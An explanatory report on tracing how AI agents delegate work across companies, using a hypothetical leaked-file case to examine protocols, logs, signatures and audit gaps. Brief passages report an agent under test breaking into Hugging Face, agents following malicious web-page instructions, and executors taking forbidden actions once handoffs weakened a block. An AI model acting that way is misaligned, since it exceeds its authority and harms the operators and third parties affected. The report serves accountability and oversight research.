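# Visibility and reconstruction of delegation among AI agents

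## Agents, principals and delegation structures

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, online services or other agents. An agent often passes part of its work to another agent, which may belong to a different company and may pass some of that work on. The systems working on a task then form a temporary structure that no person designed, and the person who set the task may see only the final answer. Researchers use "visibility" to mean what people can learn about agents in use. "Reconstruction" means working out the structure of delegation afterwards from the remaining evidence.

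When an agent causes harm, investigators need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted, according to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The update described the technical frameworks for answering those questions as still in early development.

### Who acts, and for whom

Researchers do not agree on where an ordinary program ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, sets working thresholds rather than choosing among the definitions. Among other requirements, a product must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and work towards a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions. A tool is any external system that the agent uses, such as a web browser or a storage service. A language model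 alone does not qualify, but it becomes part of an agent when developers add a scaffold, which *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes as a framework that manages the agent's calls, tools and context.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. An agent is not a legal entity, so a person or organisation that is one has to be accountable for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes "identity binding", a procedure that authenticates the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the identity public.

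The operator is the organisation that runs an agent and controls its keys and logs. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) calls this party the "deployer". *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" and distinguishes the operator from the "vendor", the company that hosts the underlying language model. The vendor can see each call to its model and the account behind the call, but not what the agent then does with its tools.

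In a delegation, an agent receives a task, and the authority to carry it out, from a principal or another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation involves more than splitting a job into pieces, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so brings in accountability for the outcome. A handoff is the single event in which one agent passes a subtask to another. A delegation lasts longer than that event, and *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines it as a durable authorization context that persists independently of any one run. If an agent sends a request, gets no reply and sends it again, there are two handoffs under one delegation.

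The delegation structure of a task consists of all the agents, services and handoffs involved in the task. A graph can show this structure as a set of points with lines between them.

### A supplier report and a leaked file

Suppose a buyer at a manufacturing firm asks assistant A, run by company 1, for a report on possible suppliers and gives A a folder of working files, one of them confidential. A starts a sub-agent, A1, to draft the report and hands the data gathering to agent B, run by company 2. Some of the supplier documents are in foreign languages, so B hands translation to agent C, run by company 3. C keeps its working files in T, a storage tool provided by company 4. During the same hour, an unrelated job for another customer also passes through B and C. The buyer receives the report, but a few days later the confidential file appears at a public web address.

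A directs A1 as a subordinate, and company 1 runs both. B is closer to an outside contractor, with its own operator and records. The buyer dealt only with A and may never have heard of companies 2, 3 and 4.

Mishra and Sharad describe such a job with two graphs. Their authority graph shows which delegation arose under which other delegation. For the buyer and the second customer it looks like this, with each indented line resting on the line above it that stands one step further left:

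```
Buyer delegates the report to A
    A delegates drafting to A1
    A delegates data gathering to B
        B delegates translation to C
Second customer delegates another job to B
    B delegates translation to C
```

T is missing because it is a tool. C uses it under the authority that C already has.

The execution graph shows which recorded action caused which other action. One stretch of it runs:

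```
A sends a request to B
    -> B downloads supplier documents
    -> B sends documents to C
    -> C saves files in T
```

In a job this small, the two graphs have nearly the same shape, but they can easily differ. If B's download fails and a timer restarts it an hour later, with nothing linking the second attempt to A's original request, the execution graph splits into two pieces, although both belong to A's delegation to B. A single action can also belong to two unrelated delegations. If C uploads both customers' files to T in one batch, the upload traces back to both the buyer and the second customer. For this reason, Mishra and Sharad warn against treating one causal chain as one unit of accountability, and they prove that ordinary records of events and their causes do not, in general, determine which delegation an action belonged to.

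### What an investigator has to establish

An investigator working for the buyer needs to find out who took part, who passed what to whom, under whose authority they did so, and whether the resulting list is complete.

The buyer can name only A. Company 1 can add A1 and B, but only company 2 can name C and only company 3 can name T, so the investigator learns whom to ask next only when the previous company answers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues noted early, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), that an investigator may not know whom to investigate. Starting from the damage is no easier. Chocron and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing the agent's actions while OpenAI separately found anomalous activity in its own evaluation, and the intrusion was attributed only when the two investigations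 connected.

The file could have leaked at several points. A may have sent B the whole folder when B needed only one document. B may have forwarded the folder to C, and C may have saved it in T under a public link. B or C may also have mixed the file into the second customer's job, and it could have leaked from there, in which case the buyer's delegation structure does not contain the last step. Liu and Yu phrase the question so that evidence can settle it, by asking which company released these exact bytes.

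They pair it with a question about authority, which is whether the company handing over the work approved that handoff. C's operator may say that the job came from B, and B's operator may deny it. The buyer will also want to know whether A had permission to share the file and whether B had permission to bring in an outside translator. Authority is separate from intent. An agent that follows a malicious instruction on a web page still acts under its delegation, and Mishra and Sharad attribute the action accordingly, without settling whether anyone intended it.

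A reconstruction is complete if it includes every agent and handoff involved. Suppose C had sent a difficult passage to an agent at a fifth company and kept no record of it. The records of companies 1, 2 and 4 would be the same as if C had not sent it. Matching records from those companies would confirm the handoffs they cover but would not reveal the fifth company's involvement.

### Logs, hashes and digital signatures

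Most of the evidence for answering these questions takes one of three forms.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, the log of an AI system can include the instructions the system received, the text it produced, its tool calls, the tools' replies and the time of each. Company 3's log might show that C received four documents from B at 14:02 and wrote five files to T at 14:05, which an investigator could ask about. But company 3 writes the log itself, decides how much detail to keep and for how long, and can alter entries later unless the log has further protection.

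A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a fixed-length output, called a hash, that serves as a short fingerprint of the input. Under the definition in NIST's *Hash function* entry, it must be computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output, or to find an input that produces a given output. If company 1 stored the hash of each file that A sent to B, the investigator can compute the hash of the leaked file and compare it with the stored hashes. A match shows that A sent B that same file, byte for byte, without company 2 having to open its archives. A mismatch is much weaker evidence, because changing one character changes the hash, so a translated or reformatted copy of the confidential file will not match the original.

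A digital signature ties data to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature assures the recipient that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains. If company 2 signs a short note stating that B sent C certain documents, with their hashes and the time, company 3 can produce that note months later, and company 2 will find it hard to deny signing it.

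A signature does not make the signed content true or harmless. Liu and Yu note that when an attacker has steered an agent, its operator's software will sign the output like any other, and the signature will correctly record that the operator released it. Anyone who steals the private key can sign in the operator's name. Signatures also depend on sound mathematics. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

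### The first proposals for visibility

"Visibility" in this sense comes from Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who defined it in *Visibility into AI Agents* as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They focused on deployed agents because testing before release does not show what tools users will connect or what goals they will set. They also wrote that methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent were lacking. They assessed three kinds of measure for increasing visibility.

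An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output showing that an agent was involved and, in more specific versions, which one. It can be a watermark in an image or a line in the header of a request. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the label, who can see it and how much it discloses. In the supplier case, an identifier on C's request would show company 4 that agent C, not a human employee, had saved the file. It would not by itself identify the buyer, since C works for many customers. Chan and colleagues suggested attaching an "agent card" with further details, such as the user, the agent's permissions and whether a person or another agent had deployed it. Five months later, *IDs for AI Systems* attached the identifier to a single instance of a system, for example one chat session. C's work for the buyer and for the second customer could then carry different labels.

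Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions automatically as they happen, so that an operator or tool provider can flag a problem and step in. Chan and colleagues thought it best suited to violations of clear rules, such as leaks of sensitive information. Company 1 might have stopped A from sending a file marked confidential to another company, or company 4 might have held back the public link until somebody approved it. Of the three measures, this is the only one that could have prevented the leak. But it does not require anyone to store what the agent did, so if the monitor missed the file, the investigator could be left with no record to work from.

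Activity logs support reconstruction most directly. Operators and tool providers would record certain inputs and outputs of an agent, in a level of detail that depends on the risk. Company 2's log would contain the request from A, the second customer's request and whatever B sent to C. Company 4's would contain the upload and the time the file became public. Each operator can in principle see everything that goes into and out of its own agent, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its service. The investigator would need records from all four companies, and some might no longer exist. In 2024, cloud providers were already offering business customers language models without logging, and Google's version kept records for 72 hours.

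Chan and colleagues wanted more research before adoption, partly because of the risks to privacy and the risk of concentrating power. The later *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposed that investigators should be able to obtain system documentation, access to the system and information about its tools, as well as logs.

Practice has moved more slowly. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable labels and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default to users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI, and 12 gave users no way to monitor usage beyond, at most, a notice when they reached the rate limit. If B resembled most of these products,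 the supplier websites it visited would have had no published way to recognise it.

Even universal identifiers would not fully solve the buyer's problem, because a label that names B does not show which of B's two customers a download was for. Research in 2026 has therefore shifted from recording agents to recording delegations. Mishra and Sharad attach a delegation identifier to each action when an agent takes it, and Liu and Yu have both companies in a handoff sign for it.

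## How agents assemble a structure during a task

In the supplier case, A found B, B found C and C connected to the storage tool T while the job was running. Different developers wrote the software at each end of these links, so the two ends need a common format. Two open standards provide one. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers requests between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers an agent's connections to its tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. The A2A project froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and moved in August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

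### Splitting the task

A begins with the buyer's request and a folder of files. Its language model writes a plan, perhaps to extract the requirements, gather data on suppliers and draft the report. A must then decide which parts to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues list its options as doing the work itself, using a sub-agent with known abilities, using an already trusted outside agent, or trying a new one. For short, routine tasks, negotiating with another agent and checking its work can take more effort than delegation saves. If that overhead falls, it will make sense for agents to delegate smaller pieces, and the same report could pass through more companies.

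Current systems mostly split tasks by simple rules of thumb. Tomašev and colleagues instead propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent delegates a subtask only if somebody can check the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it. For example, the agent would have to replace "Find good suppliers" with something checkable, such as "List suppliers of this part that hold a current quality certificate, and attach each certificate". The specification should also state the delegatee's role, its resource limits and how often it must report.

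The plan is text in agent A's context window, the material the model can draw on at a given moment. The A2A protocol has no object for a plan, so agent B receives only its own subtask.

### Finding candidates

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, describes how an agent can look for partners before or during a task. Before a task, software can read a local file or fetch a description from a known address, which tends to leave a configuration file that names the possible partners. During a task, an agent can query a discovery source when a need comes up, and the candidates may appear only in the search results.

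Under A2A, an operator describes its agent in a structured text file called an Agent Card. The simplest way to find a card is to fetch it from the operator's web domain, where every operator using this method publishes it under the same file name and path. Any program that knows company 2's domain can therefore fetch B's card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in the card, 8 of them required. The required fields include the agent's name, a description, its skills and the addresses at which it accepts work. The fields for the organisation behind the agent and for the digital signature are optional, so an investigator who holds B's card may still have to work out from the domain who runs B.

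A fixed address is useful only to an agent that already knows the domain. If B needs a translator and knows of none, it can search a registry, an index of agents. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* guide mentions public marketplaces and catalogues for a single company or team, and notes that A2A defines no standard interface for querying them, which was still true in 2026. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) confirms that A2A prescribes no single global registry. An investigator therefore has no central directory to consult, although the registry that B searched may have logged the query.

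The guide's last option is direct configuration, where a developer writes a partner's card or its address into the software. If company 1 had configured A to use B, a person would have designed that link, and company 1 could name B without checking any record of the task.

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries will scale. They argue for decentralised market hubs, where an agent advertises a task and other agents or people bid for it.

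### Choosing an agent and handing over the work

Once A has a few cards, its software places their free text in the model's context window, and the model picks an agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that no person reviews this step. A card describes skills through names, descriptions, tags and examples, which have no formal meaning that a program could match against a task. Ghumare concludes in the second part of the A2A guide that the match still depends on either a model call or a routing table that the developer writes. If a model call selected B, the reason B rather than a rival got the confidential folder lies in one model's output and the card text it read.

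A then sends B a message, the A2A object that carries the request. A message can contain text, files, links and structured data, so A could attach the whole folder or a single document. B answers with a message or a task.

A task is A2A's record of a piece of work. It holds an identifier, a context identifier that groups related tasks, a current state, a history of messages and any results. B's server generates both identifiers, according to Google Cloud's *Task* reference. A new task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". It can pause while B waits for more information or for authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A can follow its progress by asking repeatedly, by keeping a connection open, or by giving B an address for notifications.

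The results of a task are artifacts, such as B's table of suppliers. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) points out that later agents may use or relay these artifacts, so a mistake or a confidential passage in B's table can end up in A1's draft. *Agent-Canary-Mas* also describes A2A as a point-to-point interaction between one client agent and one remote agent. A chain of four companies is therefore a series of separate exchanges, each with its own objects.

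Some handoffs create no task. Ghumare warns client developers that a server may answer a request that takes little work with just a message. If C returned the translation of a one-page certificate this way, company 3 would have no task record to look up. Agents that coordinate without an explicit handoff, for example through notes in shared storage, create none of these objects.

### Further handoffs and tool calls

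When B needs a translator, it becomes the client and repeats the same steps with C. The identifiers start afresh. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, the documentation for a product that connects agents, explains how its brokers handle this. A broker is an agent that passes work on to others. Each broker creates its own task and context identifiers for the requests it receives, and keeps a mapping between those and the identifiers of the work it hands on. The original client never sees the inner ones. In the supplier case, with invented identifiers, the structure would look like this:

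```
Buyer
  -> A (company 1)
       -> A1 (company 1)          internal call
       -> B (company 2)           A2A, task b-71
            -> C (company 3)      A2A, task c-08
                 -> T (company 4) MCP, tool call "save file"
```

The label "c-08" contains no reference to "b-71". If company 2 uses software like MuleSoft's, its mapping records the connection between them. The second customer's job has also led to a task at C, so company 3 can show that B sent two jobs but cannot tell which was the buyer's without the mapping.

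Agents can pass a request for authorisation back up the chain. If C finds that a supplier document needs a password, it can pause c-08. B can then pause b-71 and pass the request to A, which may ask the buyer. The buyer may then realise that somebody beyond A is involved, though B can word the request without mentioning C.

The last line of the diagram uses MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent, here company 3's software. It creates one client for each server, and each server offers tools or data, here T's storage. C's model produces a call such as "save file" with a file and a folder name, the client sends it to T, and T returns a result. By design, a server receives only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host, and no server can see inside another.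 Company 4 can therefore store the confidential file without learning that a buyer at a manufacturing firm asked for a supplier report.

A July 2026 revision of MCP removed a convenient way to group tool calls. Under the previous version, a server could give a client a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) explains that each request is now self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs continuity between calls can issue its own handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back in later calls. Long-running jobs also get handles, but the revision removed the function for listing these jobs because, without sessions, the server cannot safely limit the list to one client's jobs. Company 4 can no longer rely on the protocol to show that C's five uploads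 belonged together. It would need its own handle or the trace fields that the same release documents.

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats MCP as the layer between agents and tools and A2A as the layer between agents. In practice the line is less firm. Jones and Blount write that it depends on the interaction rather than on the code behind the address, and that a developer can offer a simple A2A skill as an MCP tool. Tomašev and colleagues also describe delegating to a sub-agent through an MCP server. The server behind an MCP call might therefore be an agent with helpers of its own, and an investigator who assumes that every MCP call ends at a passive tool could miss another company further down the chain.

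### Returning the results and dissolving the structure

Results travel back along the same links. C returns translated documents to B, B combines them with other material in its table, and A passes the table to A1 for the draft. Each agent can rewrite what it received and omit the source. A2A does not require a second check when B marks its task as completed.

The agents then stop using the structure. Each task ends separately, and there is no shared object for the whole job to close and archive. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that a finished task cannot restart. If the buyer asks for a correction the next day, A can start a new task under the old context identifier and cite the earlier task. This links the two requests at B, but B may choose a different translator for the correction.

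How much of the record survives depends largely on settings that each operator chose for other reasons. In the A2A developer software that Ghumare describes, the default task store keeps its records in memory, so a restart erases them. Ghumare considers this acceptable for a sample but wrong for anything a customer uses. The software also offers a database store. MuleSoft's conversational memory lasts 24 hours by default and 30 days at most. It holds about the latest 200 messages of a conversation and omits tool calls and their results. Operators may well keep fuller logs elsewhere. But if company 3 relied on such a memory with default settings, the memory would have expired before the buyer's file appeared online a few days later. It also would not have included the uploads to T.

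If the companies had arranged no separate logging, the job would leave roughly the following.

| Step | Data created | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | A's plan | Disappears with A's working context |
| Finding candidates | Copies of Agent Cards, search results | Copies disappear; operators can change the published cards |
| Choosing an agent | Model output that selects B | Disappears with A's working context |
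| Handing over | Message, task and context identifiers | Survive until the task store restarts or deletes them |
| Further handoffs | New identifiers, and B's mapping to the old ones | Mapping exists only at company 2, for as long as it keeps it |
| Calling tools | Requests to T and T's replies | Saved files remain; the calls themselves may not |
| Returning results | Artifacts, final report | Report stays with the buyer; earlier versions depend on each operator |

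Since version 1.0 of A2A, a client that has lost its task identifiers can ask a server for a list of the tasks it is allowed to see. Company 1 could use this list to find A's tasks at B, if company 2 still stores them. The list would not include B's tasks at C, because A was never a party to those.

### Reassigning work before it is finished

So far each agent has kept its subtask to the end. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that agents reconsider their choices throughout the job. The paper reports no experiment, and its design would require considerably more than today's protocols provide.

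Under the proposal, an agent would assess a candidate's present condition as well as its reputation. It would check the candidate's computing power, budget and workload, how full its context window is, and what it has already delegated to others. It would then compare offers on cost, speed, quality and privacy, and negotiate terms. The agreement would be a smart contract, a program that carries out agreed terms automatically. It would specify how to verify the result, what happens if either side withdraws, and how closely the delegator may monitor the work. It would also state whether the chosen agent must do the work exactly as specified or may split it and delegate further. A could therefore, in principle, forbid B to bring in an outside translator.

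Monitoring can cover only the final result or follow the work as it proceeds. A delegator can ask for status reports or watch for indirect signs, such as new files in a shared folder. It may see only inputs and outputs, or it may also inspect the other agent's reasoning. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, each at a different company, A may have no contract with C and so no right to monitor it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed summary.

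Monitoring can lead the delegator to reassign a subtask. Some triggers come from outside the delegated work: the buyer changes or cancels the request, a service goes down, a more urgent job arrives, or a security system flags an agent. Others come from within it, as when an agent runs slowly, exceeds its budget, fails a check or stops answering. The delegator diagnoses the problem and may adjust the agent's settings, move the subtask to another agent, or split the whole task again. It can do this automatically if the failed step is reversible, but if critical work fails irreversibly, it should stop or call in a person.

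Suppose C's first translations fail B's check. B cancels the task and gives the remaining documents to D, an agent at another company. The proposal would have agents save partial work to shared storage, so D can continue from there instead of starting over. At the end, B's list of active partners includes D but not C, although C held the confidential file for half an hour. An investigator would need the history of the structure, including agents that left before the end. Tomašev and colleagues call for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, and for "liability firebreaks" that settle who is responsible for downstream failures.

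They also warn that tasks could be reassigned too often. Two barely qualified agents could pass a task back and forth, or one failure could set off a cascade of new auctions. Their remedies include waiting periods before an agent can bid again and rising fees for frequent reassignment.

The decentralised markets they prefer make delegation harder to see. In a centralised system, one agent keeps a global view of the tasks and everyone working on them, but it is also a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck. A market avoids those problems but has no agent with a global view, so reconstructing the structure would depend on every agent in the chain keeping and passing on its signed records.

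Existing protocols would need changes to support this. Tomašev and colleagues found no structured way in A2A to negotiate scope, cost and liability before work starts, and no standard place to attach proof that an agent did the work. In MCP they found no policy layer for long delegation chains. They proposed adding verification rules to the A2A task and a standard format for requesting and submitting bids. Their paper predates A2A 1.0, which standardized how to sign and verify Agent Cards, but a signed card proves only who published a description. In November 2026 Xiong and colleagues still judged that production use will need richer audit trails than A2A alone guarantees.

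### How common each kind of structure is

In the simplest structures, one product starts its own sub-agents, as A does with A1. The operator controls both the product and the sub-agents and needs no public card or registry. A company may also connect agents from several vendors inside its own organisation, such as a purchasing assistant from one supplier and a contract checker from another. Different vendors may then hold the records, but the company knows who they are and can require logs in its contracts. When agents hand work across organisations, as A, B and C do, no participant by default knows who holds all the records or has contracts that let it demand them.

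*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, classifies systems by who can set the rules. In singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, which can include both sub-agents and agents from a company's different vendors. Work across organisations falls under federated governance if the participants have agreed on common rules, or takes place in an open environment if there is no central authority. The supplier chain would be federated if all four companies had joined one marketplace with a logging rule, and open if B had found C on the internet.

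Most deployment still appears to stay within one organisation, though the evidence is indirect. Reid and colleagues describe organisations as already using agents for documents, customer queries and code, whereas agents are only "beginning to interact" across business units or organisations. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, reports that 82% of the 111 respondents who gave a deployment stage had systems in production or in a pilot. That figure includes agents whether or not they hand work to another company.

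In the most direct measurement, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 public Agent Cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A, but this corporate backing has not yet produced many agents that a stranger's agent could find. A published card does not show that anybody uses the agent, and the scan would miss cards that business partners exchange privately or through a closed registry.

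## Why the person who set the task cannot see the whole structure

The buyer in the supplier case deals only with A, although the job also involves A1, B, C and the storage tool T. Companies hide some of this structure deliberately. The designers of A2A, for example, wanted companies to work together without showing each other how their agents operate. Other parts are hidden through neglect, as when a company lets several agents log in with the same account. A company can usually correct neglect without giving up anything it values, but removing a deliberate barrier exposes something that the company or its customers wanted to protect.

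### Opacity as a design principle

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate using what they declare and exchange, without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools, a principle it calls "opaque execution". According to Ghumare, the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. Company 1 can therefore watch b-71 go from "submitted" to "completed" without seeing any sign that C exists.

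There are commercial and privacy reasons for this. The A2A Protocol project's introduction lists security and the protection of intellectual property, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds data privacy. Company 2 may have spent months learning which databases to search and which translator is reliable. If company 1 could read this in B's records, it could copy the method or hire C directly. B was also working for the second customer during the same hour, so opening its memory to company 1 could expose that customer's files. Tomašev and colleagues consider full transparency the most efficient arrangement when the data is not sensitive, but often untenable where privacy law applies or where an agent's intermediate results are trade secrets.

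The specification also requires a server to limit its answers to what the caller may see, and not to reveal that anything else exists. Ghumare advises developers to give the same reply whether a task does not exist or the caller may not see it, because otherwise a stranger could discover real tasks by trying out identifiers. Even if the buyer's investigator learned the label c-08 and asked company 3's server about it, the investigator would get the same reply as for an invented label.

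Agents are opaque by default, but they can choose to share their plans. A2A requests can carry optional metadata, and company 1 could make its business with B conditional on B using this metadata to list every agent it brings in. Without such a condition, B can comply fully with the protocol and never mention C.

### Each company sees only its neighbours

Every link in the chain has its own login. According to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, messages don't carry the identity of the user or client. The client proves its identity with credentials in the header of its web request. B can check that a request comes from company 1, and C can check that a request comes from company 2, but neither check reveals anything about the buyer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes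 reconstructing a chain across organisations as an open problem when each organisation verifies only its own link.

The table shows what each party could establish from its own records under good conditions, with full logs and a separate login for every agent. It leaves out the second customer's job.

| Party | Agents and tools it can see | Requests and handoffs it can see | Out of its sight |
|---|---|---|---|
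| Buyer | A | Buyer → A | A1, B, C, T |
| Company 1 | A, A1, B | Buyer → A, A → A1, A → B | C, T |
| Company 2 | A, B, C | A → B, B → C | Buyer, A1, T |
| Company 3 | B, C, T | B → C, C → T | Buyer, A, A1 |
| Company 4 | C, T | C → T | Buyer, A, A1, B |

The job has five links: the buyer's request, three handoffs between agents, and C's use of T. No party sees all five. Company 1 sees the most, three, but it cannot see the upload to T, where the file may have become public. The files may reveal more than the records do. If a document has the buyer's letterhead, someone at company 3 could guess who the customer is, but the letterhead does not show who delegated what to whom.

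This narrow view results partly from opacity, partly from the way web services normally check logins, and partly from neglect. The same A2A guidance recommends that clients and servers pass on shared identifiers so that people can follow a request through several systems. Because the guidance uses the word "should", a company can drop the identifiers without breaking a rule.

### Several agents behind one account

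The table assumes that company 4 can recognise C, which is often optimistic. If company 3 uses one static API key (a fixed secret that a program sends with each request) for all its agents, company 4 sees a single customer and cannot tell C's upload from an upload by any of the other agents. An O'Reilly article makes this point about agents that share a service account (a login for software rather than for a person), and adds that a key does not show whether the program presenting it is the one meant to have it. The article's author is developing a protocol to address the problem.

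*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In the survey, 43% of organisations said that their agents relied on shared or generic service accounts, and 31% said that agents sometimes operated under a human user's identity. In the second case the log is misleading, because it names an employee who may have had no part in the action. The survey was commissioned by Aembit, which sells identity software for agents.

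Unlike opacity, sharing an API key among agents does not protect anyone's secrets. A2A accepts API keys but does not require agents to share one. Developers save some work by reusing an existing account, but even company 3 then cannot tell from T's records which of its agents made the file public.

### Instructions that change on the way down

An agent that delegates work writes a new instruction for the next agent and can leave out details. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, measured a narrow form of this within a single system. An orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, had to pass on the exact field names that the finished program would use for its inputs and outputs. In 29 of 292 builds, it had a required name but did not include it in any instruction to a sub-agent before the code was written. All 29 cases occurred in tasks with attachments,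 where they affected 23% of builds. The count is a lower bound because the benchmark attributes the error to the sub-agent when the orchestrator passes on a name too late.

A requirement can also stay in the text but lose its force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed office tasks in which a rule blocked some action, such as sending out a document before a security review. One model call read the full record and correctly identified the block, and another wrote the handoff. A separate executor then chose what to do based on the handoff, without seeing the underlying policy. The main experiment had 1,296 of these episodes across six model configurations.

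No executor took the forbidden action when the handoff stated the block in full. After several simulated rounds of compression, the block lost its force in 97.2% of cases, and executors took the forbidden action in 31.9%. When handoffs deferred responsibility for the problem, the block lost its force less often (76.7%), but executors took the forbidden action more often (60.8%). Sun and colleagues designed these conditions to put pressure on the block, so the percentages do not estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary work.

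In a separate test, Sun and colleagues told executors to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective. A buyer or investigator therefore cannot infer from an acceptable report that the original instructions reached everyone.

Suppose the buyer had told A not to send the confidential file to anyone without approval, and A had told B only that the buyer "would like to be consulted about sharing". Company 2's log would contain no prohibition. An investigator who read only that log would conclude that B had done nothing wrong, and might be right. Only someone who also had the buyer's request could see that A had weakened the instruction.

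Information also gets lost on the way back up. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes an orchestrator that sent another agent to the World Bank's website for economic growth figures. The site's robots policy blocked the agent, but the orchestrator received no report of this and kept making requests that failed for the same reason. If B had tried one translator without success before finding C, A might likewise never hear of it.

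Shortening an instruction is often sensible. Sub-agents help keep the orchestrator's context small, and developers who follow A2A's guidance leave out unnecessarily sensitive information. But nobody chooses to turn a prohibition into a preference. That happens through something closer to neglect, since few handoffs mark which parts of an instruction the next agent must keep.

### Results without their history

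The last loss of information occurs in the finished work. A2A keeps a task's identifiers and metadata in separate fields from the text of its messages and results. When A1 copies B's table into the report, it copies the text but not the label b-71. The buyer then pastes two paragraphs into an email to a colleague, who has no indication that even A was involved.

Delegation credentials do not automatically solve this. As Liu and Yu point out, an authorization credential records a principal and a permission when it is issued, and need not be linked to what the agent later produces. Company 2 could prove that B had permission to gather data but still be unable to show which sentences in the report came from B.

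Reports lose their history without anyone deciding that they should. Email programs and word processors carry text, and people usually want a readable report rather than one full of task numbers. A company can keep the link between a report and its tasks in a separate file or a signed record, but somebody has to set that up before anyone copies the text.

### Three problems for an audit

In an ordinary web application, a user logs in and the application attributes each change to that login, all within one organisation. In a chain of agents, every request can carry a valid credential while nothing connects the last action to the person who set the task. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider such a request more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate. C's upload to T would be an example, because company 3 has an account, C is allowed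 to save files there, and T's software has no grounds for rejecting the upload.

They divide the difficulty into three problems. The correlation problem is matching events from agents that run at the same time, under different organisations and with different log formats. Only company 2's mapping connects b-71 to c-08, and if the companies' clocks differ by a few minutes, an investigator may put the events in the wrong order.

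The context-preservation problem concerns the purpose of the work. Agents must pass on the task that the person approved, and its limits, all the way to the final action. T's records can show that the public link was a mistake only if they contain some trace of the buyer's request for a private report. Any agent along the way can remove that trace by summarising.

The third is temporal reconstruction. All the intermediate logs have to remain available, consistent and searchable for as long as an investigation may need them. Delegation makes this harder because the investigator discovers the companies one after another. If company 3 deletes its logs after 14 days, and companies 1 and 2 each take 10 days to answer a request, company 3's logs will have been gone for almost a week by the time the investigator hears of it.

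Keeping every log indefinitely is also risky. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agents' reasoning and people's personal data, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. The A2A specification also tells developers to minimise the logging of sensitive or personal information. Company 3 may have carefully chosen its 14-day limit to protect privacy, but the investigator would still lack the deleted records.

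### How many organisations can trace their agents

Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. If the survey is representative, they write, accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments.

The survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), supports a weaker claim. It found that 28% of respondents can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system", which would include an organisation that could trace an action to a scheduling program but not to a person. The phrase "human sponsor" appears in the account by Strata, which commissioned the survey. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the remaining answers: 46% could trace actions in some environments, 9% could not trace them at all and 16% were unsure.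 The three-quarters figure therefore counts nearly half the respondents, who had partial tracing, as having none.

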